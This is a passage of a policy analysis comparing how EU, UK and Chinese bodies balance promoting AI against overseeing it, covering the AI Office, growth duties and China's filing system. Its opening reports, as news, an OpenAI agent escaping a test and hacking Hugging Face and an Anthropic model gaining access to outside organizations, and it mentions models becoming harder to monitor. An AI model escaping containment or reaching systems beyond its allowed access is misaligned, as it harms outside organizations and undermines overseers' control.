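The office then turned to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organizations. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October the office had sent both companies requests about the incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relayed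 a Euronews report.

In November, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By December 6 the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against either.

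The office acted firmly in these cases, but they are a weak test of whether its promotion work conflicts with enforcement. It is meant to promote European industry, and a case against OpenAI or Anthropic does little harm to a European rival. A serious finding against Mistral, the French developer, would be more informative. The incidents had also made headlines around the world, so the office would have looked bad if it had done nothing.

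The Commission might still drop the matter on legal grounds, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure of risk assessment, though legal experts have doubted that the Act reaches that far. If the Commission closes the case, critics may suspect that it wanted to protect adoption, but it could simply have expected to lose in court.

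### What does the office promote?

The office's promotion work is mostly about computing power and adoption. The AI Continent action plan of April 2025 aims to help European researchers and industries build more AI, partly through "AI factories", centers with supercomputers that start-ups can use. The Commission also hopes to raise €20 billion for up to five much larger "gigafactories". The 2024 decision requires the office to cooperate with EuroHPC, the EU's joint venture for supercomputers.

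The Apply AI strategy followed in October 2025. It encourages companies, especially small ones, to use AI, and the Commission said it would mobilize about €1 billion. An earlier program, GenAI4EU, supports new uses of AI in 14 industrial sectors and in public services.

These sums aren't the office's own budget. Much of the money comes from existing EU programs, member states or private investors, and other bodies spend a good deal of it. The sums therefore don't show how the office divides its effort between promotion and safety.

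Promoting AI gives the Commission regular opportunities for good publicity, such as the Apply AI Summit it held in November 2026 as part of a European AI Innovation Month. But the summer's incidents also drew public attention to enforcement, and Virkkunen announced the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic at an AI summit in Dublin. The multitask model predicts this pressure on the two companies when people notice safety work, and the office's effort could fade when news coverage declines.

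### Writing the rules with the companies

The AI Office's enforcement and promotion roles overlapped early, in the code of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Act states developers' duties in broad terms, and the code explains in more detail how to meet them. Developers that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign it must show this in some other way.

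Under the 2024 decision, the office was both to encourage such codes and to monitor how well they work, and to set up forums in which AI developers could help write them. Independent experts led the drafting and took comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaigners. The Commission published the code in July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but according to the Commission, most of the developers with systemic-risk duties have signed.

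The office had a reason to accept a milder code, because a strict one that nobody signed would have been of little use. But a body responsible only for safety would also have wanted signatures, and it would have needed help from the developers, who know most about testing their own models. To tell whether the office's task of promoting adoption weakened the code, one would need to know which changes its officials asked for and why.

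A clearer weakness is that the office has to rely heavily on what developers tell it. Uuk reports that in November 2026, Pour Demain and other groups wrote in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, such as how much computing power a developer used. The FAA had a similar problem with Boeing, which knew more about its aircraft than the regulator did.

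### The digital omnibus

The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025 as part of a "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital laws. The European Parliament and Council adopted the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, on July 8, 2026 and published it on July 24.

Its most important delay is to the rules for "high-risk" AI. The duties for uses such as screening job applicants will apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed tying the delay to when technical standards were ready, but the final law has fixed dates.

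The law attributes the delay to late standards and to national enforcement authorities that were not ready in time. These reasons are plausible, since companies can hardly comply with requirements that nobody has spelled out. But the law also cites late guidance, and preparing guidance is one of the AI Office's tasks. Promotion work may have taken staff time away from the guidance, or the Act may have set too tight a timetable.

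The Commission's website lists the omnibus, along with Apply AI and GenAI4EU, among initiatives to promote AI development and adoption. DG CONNECT, which has to enforce much of the Act, was therefore also promoting the industry by proposing to relax the Act. This is the best evidence that the two tasks have affected each other in the EU. It doesn't prove that the office bent a rule, because elected legislators openly debated and passed the changes.

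The omnibus was also not a simple retreat from oversight. It left the office's powers over general-purpose models alone, and they began on schedule. It added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. It also moved some supervision from national authorities to the office, which is now the only supervisor for two groups of AI systems, with some exceptions:

- systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT
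- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

For these systems the office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. If a national authority suspects a violation, the office has four months to say whether it will act. The law requires the office to have "adequate resources" for enforcement but doesn't guarantee a sum.

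The same law lets the office run a "regulatory sandbox", where companies develop and test products under a regulator's supervision before selling them. Small companies will get priority. A sandbox can improve safety, because officials may spot a fault while it is still cheap to fix. But the office will be helping companies bring to market products that it may later have to investigate. Companies also can't be fined under the Act during the trial if they follow the agreed plan and the office's guidance in good faith. If the office later finds a serious fault in such a product, it may have to admit that its advice was poor.

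The omnibus also changed how the Commission assesses the code of practice. Previously, the Commission could have approved the code through a formal act, which would have needed the backing of a committee of member states. Now it publishes its own assessment of whether the code is adequate, after considering the AI Board's opinion. The Commission therefore helps to produce the code and also judges it, with less outside oversight than before.

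### Why not an independent agency?

The European Parliament's 2023 version of the AI Act would have made the office an independent EU body with its own legal personality. Negotiators made it part of the Commission instead, according to *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), a blog post based on reporting by Euractiv. The post also says that the office's degree of autonomy remained sensitive within the Commission.

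The Commission's 2024 decision gives its reasons only briefly, citing a "twin objective" of encouraging the use of AI and dealing with its risks, and calling for a single EU-wide system of governance. The Commission also wanted the office to start preparing before the Act passed, and it could create an internal unit quickly, by a simple decision. EU case law limits how much discretion the EU can delegate to an agency, which would have made it harder to give an independent body the power to ban a model.

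The omnibus adds that central supervision makes enforcement more coherent. That is a good reason not to have 27 national authorities each investigate ChatGPT, but it doesn't explain why the officials who investigate ChatGPT should have the same director as those who run Apply AI. The Commission could have put enforcement in a separate directorate without losing that coherence.

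## How do growth duties on UK regulators affect their oversight of AI?

The growth duty itself is probably too weak to change much of what British regulators do about AI. It requires them to consider economic growth but lets them decide against it. Ministers have put more direct pressure on regulators since January 2026 by asking for plans to enable AI, agreeing growth goals and reviewing performance. A bill announced in May would strengthen the duty and let companies test AI products under relaxed rules, but it had not become law by late November.

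The growth duty matters for AI because Britain has no general AI regulator. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and Ofcom oversees communications and online safety. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) covers AI in medical devices, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) in aircraft, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in workplaces. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that no single body coordinates this work, and that the gaps leave some people harmed by AI without redress. The government's plans for new laws, announced in May, did not fill those gaps, and the law firm Lewis Silkin noted in *King's Speech 2026* (2026) that they included no dedicated AI bill.

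### What does "have regard to" mean?

Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015, in force since 2017, applies to anyone who exercises a regulatory function that a minister has listed in an order. They must have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth, which includes considering how important it is for growth that they act only when necessary and in a proportionate way.

According to the UK government's statutory guidance, *Growth Duty* (2024), regulatory functions include setting requirements, issuing standards or guidance, and enforcing them. A 2024 order extended the duty to Ofcom, including its online safety work but excluding some competition powers. Local councils are exempt, as are functions that belong to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments. The duty also doesn't apply to UK AISI, because it has no statutory functions.

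In British law, a regulator that must have regard to something must consider it genuinely and with an open mind, but decides for itself how much weight to give it. Regulators must also have regard to the guidance, and should record their reasons if they depart from it.

When growth and protection conflict, the guidance lets the regulator decide whether another duty takes precedence over growth. It rules out pursuing growth "at the expense of necessary protections" and adds that having regard to growth does not mean less regulation. However, it also allows a regulator to choose a more innovative or trade-friendly option that it would otherwise have rejected. The guidance doesn't settle the hard question of which protections are necessary.

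The growth duty is looser than the FAA's duty to encourage aviation. Regulators are supposed to consider the whole economy over the medium to long term, so Ofcom doesn't have to want any particular AI company to succeed. It could even decide that being strict would be better for growth, for instance because a chatbot that helps fraudsters costs other businesses more than it earns.

### A complaint about an AI product

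The Joint Committee heard about AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Suppose warehouse workers complain to the ICO about software that scores them from camera footage and recommends whom to discipline. A fast-growing British start-up makes the software. The ICO has received complaints about ten such products and has staff for three investigations.

The growth duty could enter the ICO's decision at several points:

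1. The ICO decides whether AI at work is a priority this year. The guidance is aimed mainly at strategic decisions like this one, so officials should consider what a campaign against such software would do to the wider economy.
2. It decides whether to investigate this product. Checking compliance is a regulatory function, so officials must ask whether an investigation is needed and how intrusive it has to be. They might send the company questions before they inspect anything.
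3. If it finds a breach, it chooses a remedy. Officials might order the company to correct the software instead of stopping its use, provided that this protects the workers.
4. If the case might be criminal, the duty still applies when officials decide whether to refer it to a prosecutor. It does not apply to bringing or conducting criminal proceedings, or to conducting civil ones.

A growth duty doesn't always give regulators a reason to be lenient. A company that spends money on making its software accurate loses sales to a competitor that doesn't, and according to the guidance on the duty, breaking the rules harms businesses that follow them.

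The growth duty is most likely to affect oversight when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has to choose which AI products to examine, for example three out of ten. Several choices would be reasonable, so an official who wants to avoid a complaint from a start-up or its supporters in government can leave that company's product off the list without breaking any rule. Nobody outside the ICO would see that concern for growth had affected the choice.

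### What could a court review?

The start-up could ask for judicial review, in which a court examines only whether a public body acted lawfully. The company would have to show that the ICO ignored growth, misunderstood the duty, acted unfairly or reached a decision no reasonable regulator could have reached. A note on the file showing that officials had thought seriously about growth would usually defeat the first argument. Even if officials had forgotten to consider growth, a court in England and Wales must normally refuse a remedy when the result would very probably have been the same.

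The workers could challenge a decision to drop the case by arguing that the ICO had treated growth as overriding, and the guidance would support that argument. But judges rarely interfere with how a regulator uses limited staff, and the ICO could truthfully say that it had staff for only three cases.

If the ICO fined the start-up, the company could appeal to a tribunal, which can reconsider the merits. Judicial review therefore matters most for earlier decisions about what to investigate. The workers are at a disadvantage there, because a company under investigation knows about it and can hire lawyers, while people affected by a product may never learn that the regulator decided not to investigate.

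### What did the auditors find?

The best evidence on the growth duty comes from *Regulating for growth* (January 2026), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. The office surveyed regulators subject to the duty, received answers from 56, and interviewed regulators and the departments that sponsor them.

About 40 of the 56 regulators (71%) said they had taken specific steps to implement the growth duty. Some had added growth to their assessments of new rules, while others had made it more prominent in their decisions. Ofgem, the energy regulator, said the duty had contributed to its decision to speed up £28 billion of investment in electricity transmission. The ICO had launched an online tool that helped 6,000 businesses write privacy notices.

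These answers show that many regulators either take the duty seriously or want to appear to. The auditors did not check what the regulators had done. The other 29% did not necessarily break the law, since a regulator can consider growth case by case without a special program.

The National Audit Office could not establish whether the growth duty had made a material difference to growth, because the government had no data to show it. The business department had no definitive list of the regulators the duty covers, and when it asked regulators to report voluntarily in 2024, only 18 did. Parliament had also scrutinised the duty little, with only four select committee hearings mentioning it since its introduction.

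The audit examined growth, so it is also poor evidence on whether the duty has weakened protection. A regulator that added growth to its impact assessments may have dropped an unnecessary form or a useful safety test, and the survey figures don't show which.

In June 2026 the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who follow up audits of government, found that the Treasury and the business department lacked a "robust plan" for cutting the cost of regulation to business, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026).

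### From growth in general to AI in particular

Ministers turned the broad duty into requests about AI on January 28, 2026. In a template letter, Kendall and Kyle (2026), in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, asked regulators to publish plans by May. Liz Kendall was then technology secretary and Peter Kyle business secretary. They suggested that regulators:

- explain how existing rules apply to AI
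- adapt approval procedures for products that change after approval
- consider whether they could make anonymized data available to developers
- set up supervised trials where uncertainty about the rules holds products back.

Some of this would also improve oversight. Approving a medical AI tool once doesn't work well if its maker updates it every month, which is a problem for patients as well as the company.

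The letter's reporting request was more one-sided. Regulators were to report each year on how their approach had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth, with "transparent metrics", and on any barriers they still needed to remove. The request did not include counts of unsafe products stopped or complaints investigated. The multitask model predicts that this one-sided reporting will shift regulators' effort towards promotion.

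Departments have since agreed more detailed goals with most of the 16 regulators that the government considers most important for growth. The AI tasks below come from the UK government's *Growth Goals 26/27*.

| Regulator | Main AI task | Safety or protection in the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | First guidance on AI in aviation; use of AI in its own work | Adoption should be safe and trustworthy |
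| HSE | Guidance on how workplace safety law applies to AI and robots | Safety benchmarks, developed with industry |
| MHRA | New framework for healthcare AI | Adoption should be fast, safe and trusted |
| Ofcom | Study of AI in telecoms and of rules that may hinder it | Search for gaps in consumer protection |
| ICO | None agreed yet | None agreed yet |

Most of these tasks are harmless, and HSE's guidance is as much oversight as promotion, because companies are more likely to follow rules they understand. The MHRA's goal of making Britain the best place to develop and launch healthcare AI is more troubling. By April 2027, the agency plans to start counting the AI and software devices that enter the market through British approval routes. That number will rise whether the devices are good or bad, so if ministers judge the agency by it, officials who ask for another clinical study will make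 their own results look worse.

Ministers can now raise such figures at regular performance reviews. According to the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026), they have reviewed all the key regulators once and will now do so twice a year. A public dashboard shows how each regulator is performing.

The pressure can also reach individual officials. Natural England, the conservation regulator, agreed to include a goal about taking a proportionate approach to risk in all its staff's performance agreements. The goal doesn't concern AI, but it shows how a government can influence decisions too small to reach a court. An ICO official choosing which three of ten cases to pursue might pay more attention to an annual appraisal than to the growth duty in section 108.

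### What would a stronger duty change?

The government announced the Regulating for Growth Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026. The *King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (UK government, 2026) describe a "statutory mandate to prioritise growth" for leading regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Natural England and the Environment Agency. Ministers would get a legal power to issue "strategic steers" that define what growth means for each regulator, and regulators would have to report on what they had done.

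The notes also state that regulators "must continue to prioritise their core duties", such as safety. A regulator can't put both growth and safety first when they conflict, so the bill's final wording matters a good deal. If regulators still only have to consider growth, courts will probably treat the new duty much like the old one. But if the law requires them to pursue growth unless safety clearly prevents it, a company could argue that HSE needed stronger evidence before acting.

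Ministerial steers could affect regulators more than the growth duty does. Under the present law, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can meet a general duty by explaining how it considered growth. If a minister tells it to speed up the use of warehouse robots, officials who want to delay the use of a particular robot will have to explain why they departed from a specific instruction. The government says regulators will keep their operational independence, which should stop ministers from deciding individual cases, but ministers could still discourage regulators from pursuing some kinds of case.

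In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Carr (2026) doubts that the bill will make much difference. Regulators already have so many duties that officials who tried to count Natural England's gave up at 400. Former heads of the water and energy regulators told Carr that they could do more or less whatever they wanted, because some duty would always justify it. He thinks another layer of duties would complicate the system without changing many decisions. Carr had spent three years on proposals for a more ambitious bill, so he had reasons to be disappointed with this one.

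Carr's argument also raises a concern about safety. If a regulator can justify almost any decision, a stronger growth duty will give it another respectable reason to neglect an AI risk, even though the duty won't force it to do so.

The bill has moved slowly. The July progress report still called it "upcoming." In September, HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) promised that the bill's powers for supervised trials would be ready to use in 2027. On November 25, Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) still described the bill as proposed.

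The government has revived the Better Regulation Executive, which is supposed to help cut the administrative cost of regulation by 25%, or £5.6 billion a year. The target covers what businesses spend on showing that they comply, not the cost of complying. The National Audit Office gives the example of a landlord, who pays an administrative cost for an energy certificate and a compliance cost for insulation. This distinction is less reassuring for AI, because a regulator can inspect insulation but often has to rely on a developer's test records to know how a model behaves. Cutting paperwork could therefore also reduce what the regulator knows about the model.

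### The AI Growth Lab

The bill would also let the government suspend or change existing rules during a sandbox trial. It plans to use this power for an "AI Growth Lab", which would cover AI products in many sectors, from banking to education. It would work roughly like this:

1. A company has an AI product that an existing rule prevents or discourages.
2. The government relaxes the rule for a trial in real conditions, with safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights.
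3. The company tests the product under a regulator's supervision.
4. If the trial succeeds, the government can quickly make the change permanent.

Trials can improve oversight. Some rules are written as if a human does the work, and a regulator learns more from watching an AI system do it than from arguing about what might happen. The MHRA already runs a trial program for medical AI, called AI Airlock. Even Carr, who dislikes the stronger duty, thinks a general power to hold trials is overdue.

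The fourth step is the weak point because a trial can miss a rare danger. Suppose an AI tool seriously harms one patient in 10,000, and a trial includes 2,000 patients. There is about an 82% chance that the tool will harm none of them, and the trial will look like a success. If hospitals then use it on a million patients, it will harm about 100. So a trial that tests only whether a product works and sells is not enough to justify repealing a safety rule.

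According to the July progress report, the first labs would favor products with the most "strategic value for the UK", including those that fit the government's plans for a domestic AI industry. So the government would choose a product for its economic promise, then help decide from the trial whether it was safe enough to justify changing the law. The officials who picked the product would have a reason to see the trial as a success. An independent evaluator using measures of success fixed in advance would reduce this problem.

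### Are British regulators too cautious?

Kingman and Vadera (2026) argue in *Taming Leviathan* that government departments are under constant pressure to regulate but don't bear the costs, which fall on businesses, consumers and public services. The number of British regulators has grown by more than 30% since 2000. Surveys suggest that the smallest firms spend about 18 times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones.

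They want the government to limit the total cost of regulation, cut regulators' staff substantially and create a statutory Innovation Office to oversee trials of new products. But they also want regulators to have more freedom to hire specialists. For AI, this freedom may matter more than the other proposals, because a small team that can test models is more useful than a large team that can't.

Willetts (2026), who leads the government's Regulatory Innovation Office, criticizes regulators in *Regulation and innovation*. According to King's College London's summary of the paper, *Lord Willetts sets out vision for pro-innovation regulation to boost UK growth*, regulators concentrate on narrowly defined risks and struggle to assess wider benefits.

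Healthcare is the strongest case for this view. According to the King's Speech notes, nearly 750,000 patients' scans went unread for more than four weeks in the past year, and each four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by about 10%. If an AI tool can read scans reliably, slow approval can lead to deaths, as it can with drugs.

But the example is less useful for software that scores warehouse workers. An investigation that delays such a product mostly costs its maker and the warehouses money, while a worker can lose a job because of a wrong score. The case for speed depends on what people lose by waiting, and a general duty to consider growth doesn't distinguish between a cancer test and a disciplinary tool.

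The Prosperity Institute argues in *The regulatory growth duty is hampering growth* that the growth duty will always lose to other rules, because regulators are naturally cautious and suffer more from a scandal than from regulating too much. It complains that they are "serving two masters". This is the usual objection to combined mandates, but the institute raises it out of concern for growth rather than safety.

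### Or are they too weak?

The opposing worry is that regulators already lack the powers and clear responsibilities they need to deal with AI, and that pressure for growth will make them more hesitant. The Joint Committee described the law as patchy and confused. It also objected that large AI developers can pass liability to the organizations that use their products, which know less about the risks. A regulator unsure whether its powers cover a product will be less inclined to test them in court if ministers are asking it to remove barriers.

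Weak enforcement can also hurt growth if it reduces public trust in AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in November that recent incidents with AI agents had already damaged that trust. On this view, the growth duty is sometimes a reason for regulators to be stricter.

The government has moved towards stricter oversight as well as leniency. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for a cybersecurity bill. The clause would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based. This power could cover models that fall between the remits of existing regulators. But the government, which would hold the power, also wants the same companies to invest.

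Both sides would benefit from a clearer statement of how much risk is acceptable. The National Audit Office found that ministers wanted regulators to be less risk-averse, but that the Treasury and the business department had not asked other departments to say how much risk regulators should accept. It gave the example of mortgages, where looser affordability rules let more people buy homes but also cause more repossessions. For medical AI, ministers would have to say how many missed tumors are tolerable in return for faster scans. That question is politically difficult, but if ministers don't answer it, the MHRA has to guess and will be blamed if it guesses wrong.

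### Would enforcement figures settle the argument?

Comparing the number of investigations and the size of fines before and after the growth duty applied to the ICO and Ofcom would be a misleading way to judge whether it weakened enforcement, because both regulators gained powers soon afterwards. The ICO came under the duty in 2017, and a year later the maximum fine for a data protection breach rose from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ofcom came under it in 2024 and could begin enforcing the main duties of the Online Safety Act in 2025, so its online safety cases were bound to increase from almost nothing regardless of the growth duty.

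Comparing regions won't help much either. The British government is responsible for data protection, online safety and medicines throughout the country, so no Scottish or Welsh regulator does the same work without the growth duty. Northern Ireland's own workplace safety regulator isn't subject to the duty, but it probably handles too few AI cases for a useful comparison.

Records of the cases that regulators decided not to pursue would be more useful. If the ICO published its reasons for closing AI complaints, including any weight it gave to growth, outsiders could see whether start-ups or products that ministers favored got easier treatment. The bill's new reporting requirements could produce such records, but only if regulators must report what they gave up for growth as well as what they did to promote it.

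## How does China divide AI development and AI safety among its agencies?

China assigns most AI promotion and most AI oversight to different agencies, so it separates the two functions more than South Korea or Singapore does. But Communist Party leaders decide how much weight each aim gets, and the agencies have tightened and relaxed their rules accordingly. Oversight has mostly concerned chatbots' output on political subjects. For dangers such as biological weapons, China relies on research institutes and has no national testing agency like UK AISI.

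### The regulator and the industry ministry

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) controls online content, regulates data, and has written and enforced most of the country's binding rules on AI. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, lists CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labels for AI-made content. CAC also serves as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace. Xi Jinping used to chair that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now.

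The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) mainly builds up the AI industry. In June 2026 it published guidelines with 17 tasks for developing AI together with telecoms networks and computing power, according to Global Times' *China's top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026). It also writes technical standards. That August, a vice minister said China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). MIIT also co-signs CAC's AI rules, and its research institutes do much of the technical work behind them.

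The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across the government and leads a national plan to spread AI through the economy. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where AI research is heading and funds major projects.

### "Coordinate development and security"

Chinese officials use a stock phrase, "coordinating development and security," to describe how the two aims relate. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so it can cover a model that helps someone make a toxin, a leak of personal data, or a chatbot that criticizes the Party.

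China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026 (Library of Congress, *China*, 2026). Its new Article 3 requires cybersecurity work to follow the leadership of the Communist Party and to "coordinate development and security", as translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. A new Article 20 provides for state support for AI research and algorithms and, according to the law firm Linklaters, for training data and computing power. It also calls for better ethical rules and closer monitoring of AI's risks.

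The law doesn't rank the two aims, and neither did the US Federal Aviation Act of 1958. But Article 3 begins with Party leadership, so a Chinese official who is unsure which aim should take priority has a reason to look to the Party for guidance.

CAC's draft rules on generative AI, published in April 2023, were fairly restrictive. The final version, three months later, called for equal emphasis on development and security. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, link the change to the Party's wish to revive the economy after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

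### How a chatbot gets approved

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has trained its own chatbot and wants to offer it to the public. It has to file the service with CAC, in roughly these steps:

1. The company talks informally to the cyberspace office of its province. No regulation requires this, but companies do it as a matter of course, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a firm that sells compliance advice.
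2. It tests the chatbot against criteria from TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards that works closely with CAC.
3. It files through the local office, and the national CAC completes the filing together with "relevant departments", which its notices don't name.
4. CAC adds the service to a public list. Products that use the model must display its name and number.

Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* explains that the criteria cover 31 risks in five categories. They apply to both the training data and the answers. An October 2023 draft would have banned any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or inappropriate. Some criteria would be familiar to testers anywhere, but TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* also includes instructions on how a chatbot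 should handle Chinese history and the political system.

A company testing its chatbot needs at least 2,000 questions to check the chatbot's answers, another 500 that it should refuse, and 500 that it should not refuse, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The last group makes it harder for a chatbot that avoids every awkward subject to pass. This protects usefulness a little, although the company does the testing itself.

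The start-up could avoid most of this by building on someone else's approved model. If it only calls that model through an online connection, it registers with the local cyberspace office instead. Changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, would probably require the full procedure, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*.

MIIT, the ministry that promotes the industry, has little visible say over this particular chatbot, but it has more say over the criteria the regulator uses to decide which chatbots pass. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to MIIT, is the first organization named among the drafters of TC260's requirements. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, MIIT also adopted the earlier rules on deepfakes jointly with CAC and the police ministry.

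### Is filing the same as a license?

Scholars disagree about how much power the filing system gives CAC. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two accounts. Angela Zhang reported that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a license to launch. Sheehan wrote that, in practice, regulators began to treat registration more like licensing.

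The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) approved about 20 generative AI services a month in 2024 and about 66 a month in September and October 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* lists 302 services that had completed the national filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. By October 31, 2026, the total had reached 1,245, and another 955 applications had been registered locally, according to CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

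At that rate, the system is not keeping most chatbots off the market. But the notice doesn't say how many companies CAC turned away, how long the others waited or what they had to change. A regulator can approve many products and still have strong control over all of them, because each company knows it needs approval.

The bigger weakness is that the filing requirement covers only services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. That test makes sense for propaganda but works poorly for biological risks, because a model that a single company uses to design molecules might never need to file, however dangerous its abilities.

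CAC has begun to look at other risks. In 2025 TC260 and CNCERT, a cybersecurity body also under CAC, published version 2.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses extreme risks such as loss of human control. Its more than 30 measures include ways to restore an earlier version of a model and checks on outside tools, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework isn't binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, thought it could preview future standards and possibly regulations. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. That month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

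### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which has no testing staff of its own. It launched in Paris in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. Its founders were Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, two Shanghai research institutes, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two institutes that belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

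In June 2025, Singer and his co-authors found no sign that the association had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. They concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) similarly presented it as a way for China to take part in international discussions after the other institutes had formed a network without it.

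That exclusion helps explain why the association exists. In 2024, as the United States prepared to host the network's first meeting, foreign contacts told Chinese experts that China would need an institute even to be considered for an invitation, according to Sheehan. Parts of the bureaucracy then competed to control the new body. Rival institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

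A network let the government avoid choosing one institution over its rivals, cost little, and left the regulators' powers unchanged. Canada, France and India had also spread the work over several institutions. But a network has no director who can order a test, and no member is clearly required to act on a bad result.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that an NDRC official has publicly confirmed the association's government backing. Sheehan heard that the association, although not formally part of the government, comes under the NDRC. If so, a body meant to represent safety answers to the agency in charge of spreading AI through the economy.

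The China Center for Information Industry Development, one of the two MIIT members, is also an odd choice for a safety body because it has done little work on AI risks. It coordinates more than 20 organizations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to represent development interests, or just to provide administrative support.

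### What has the association produced?

The association has issued statements and held meetings. Its founding document called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. In December 2024, an industry alliance guided by MIIT published a set of safety commitments by Chinese companies, with 17 signatories. The association reissued the commitments in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on the most advanced models. DeepSeek signed the first version but was missing from the second.

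The commitments resemble those that developers made at the Seoul summit in 2024. AI Frontiers noted in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also inconsistent.

The members have done the testing. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organization based in Beijing, published a method for managing the risks of advanced models, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. They used software from UK AISI for some of the tests. The laboratory also develops models, so it has its own interests in the results.

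A year later, the association still mainly hosted events. In July 2026 it held a closed-door workshop in Shanghai with more than 70 participants, including delegates from Britain and the United States, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The computer scientist Andrew Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress in automating tests of advanced models. The organizers' account doesn't mention any tests by the association itself.

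The name of the China AI Safety and Development Association pairs the same two aims as the Cybersecurity Law. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety" and ends with words meaning "research network" instead of "association". Singer and colleagues think the difference may be meant to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

That is possible, but the name is weak evidence. Tsinghua, one of the organizers, kept the Chinese order in its own English report on the launch, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), so it was apparently unaware of any diplomatic reason for the reversal. The association's lack of a budget is better evidence of how much the government wanted from it at home.

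### Whose standards?

CAC and MIIT are most likely to interfere with each other's work when setting standards, because both have bodies that write them. TC260's standards matter most to companies that need CAC's approval. The standards bodies under MIIT work more on how to use AI in industry, and they also test and certify products.

If both wrote a standard for AI agents that repair machinery, TC260 might want a person to confirm every irreversible step, while a body that wants factories to adopt agents might accept a check at the end of the shift. The manufacturer would prefer the second standard and have little reason to follow the first unless a binding rule or a buyer required it.

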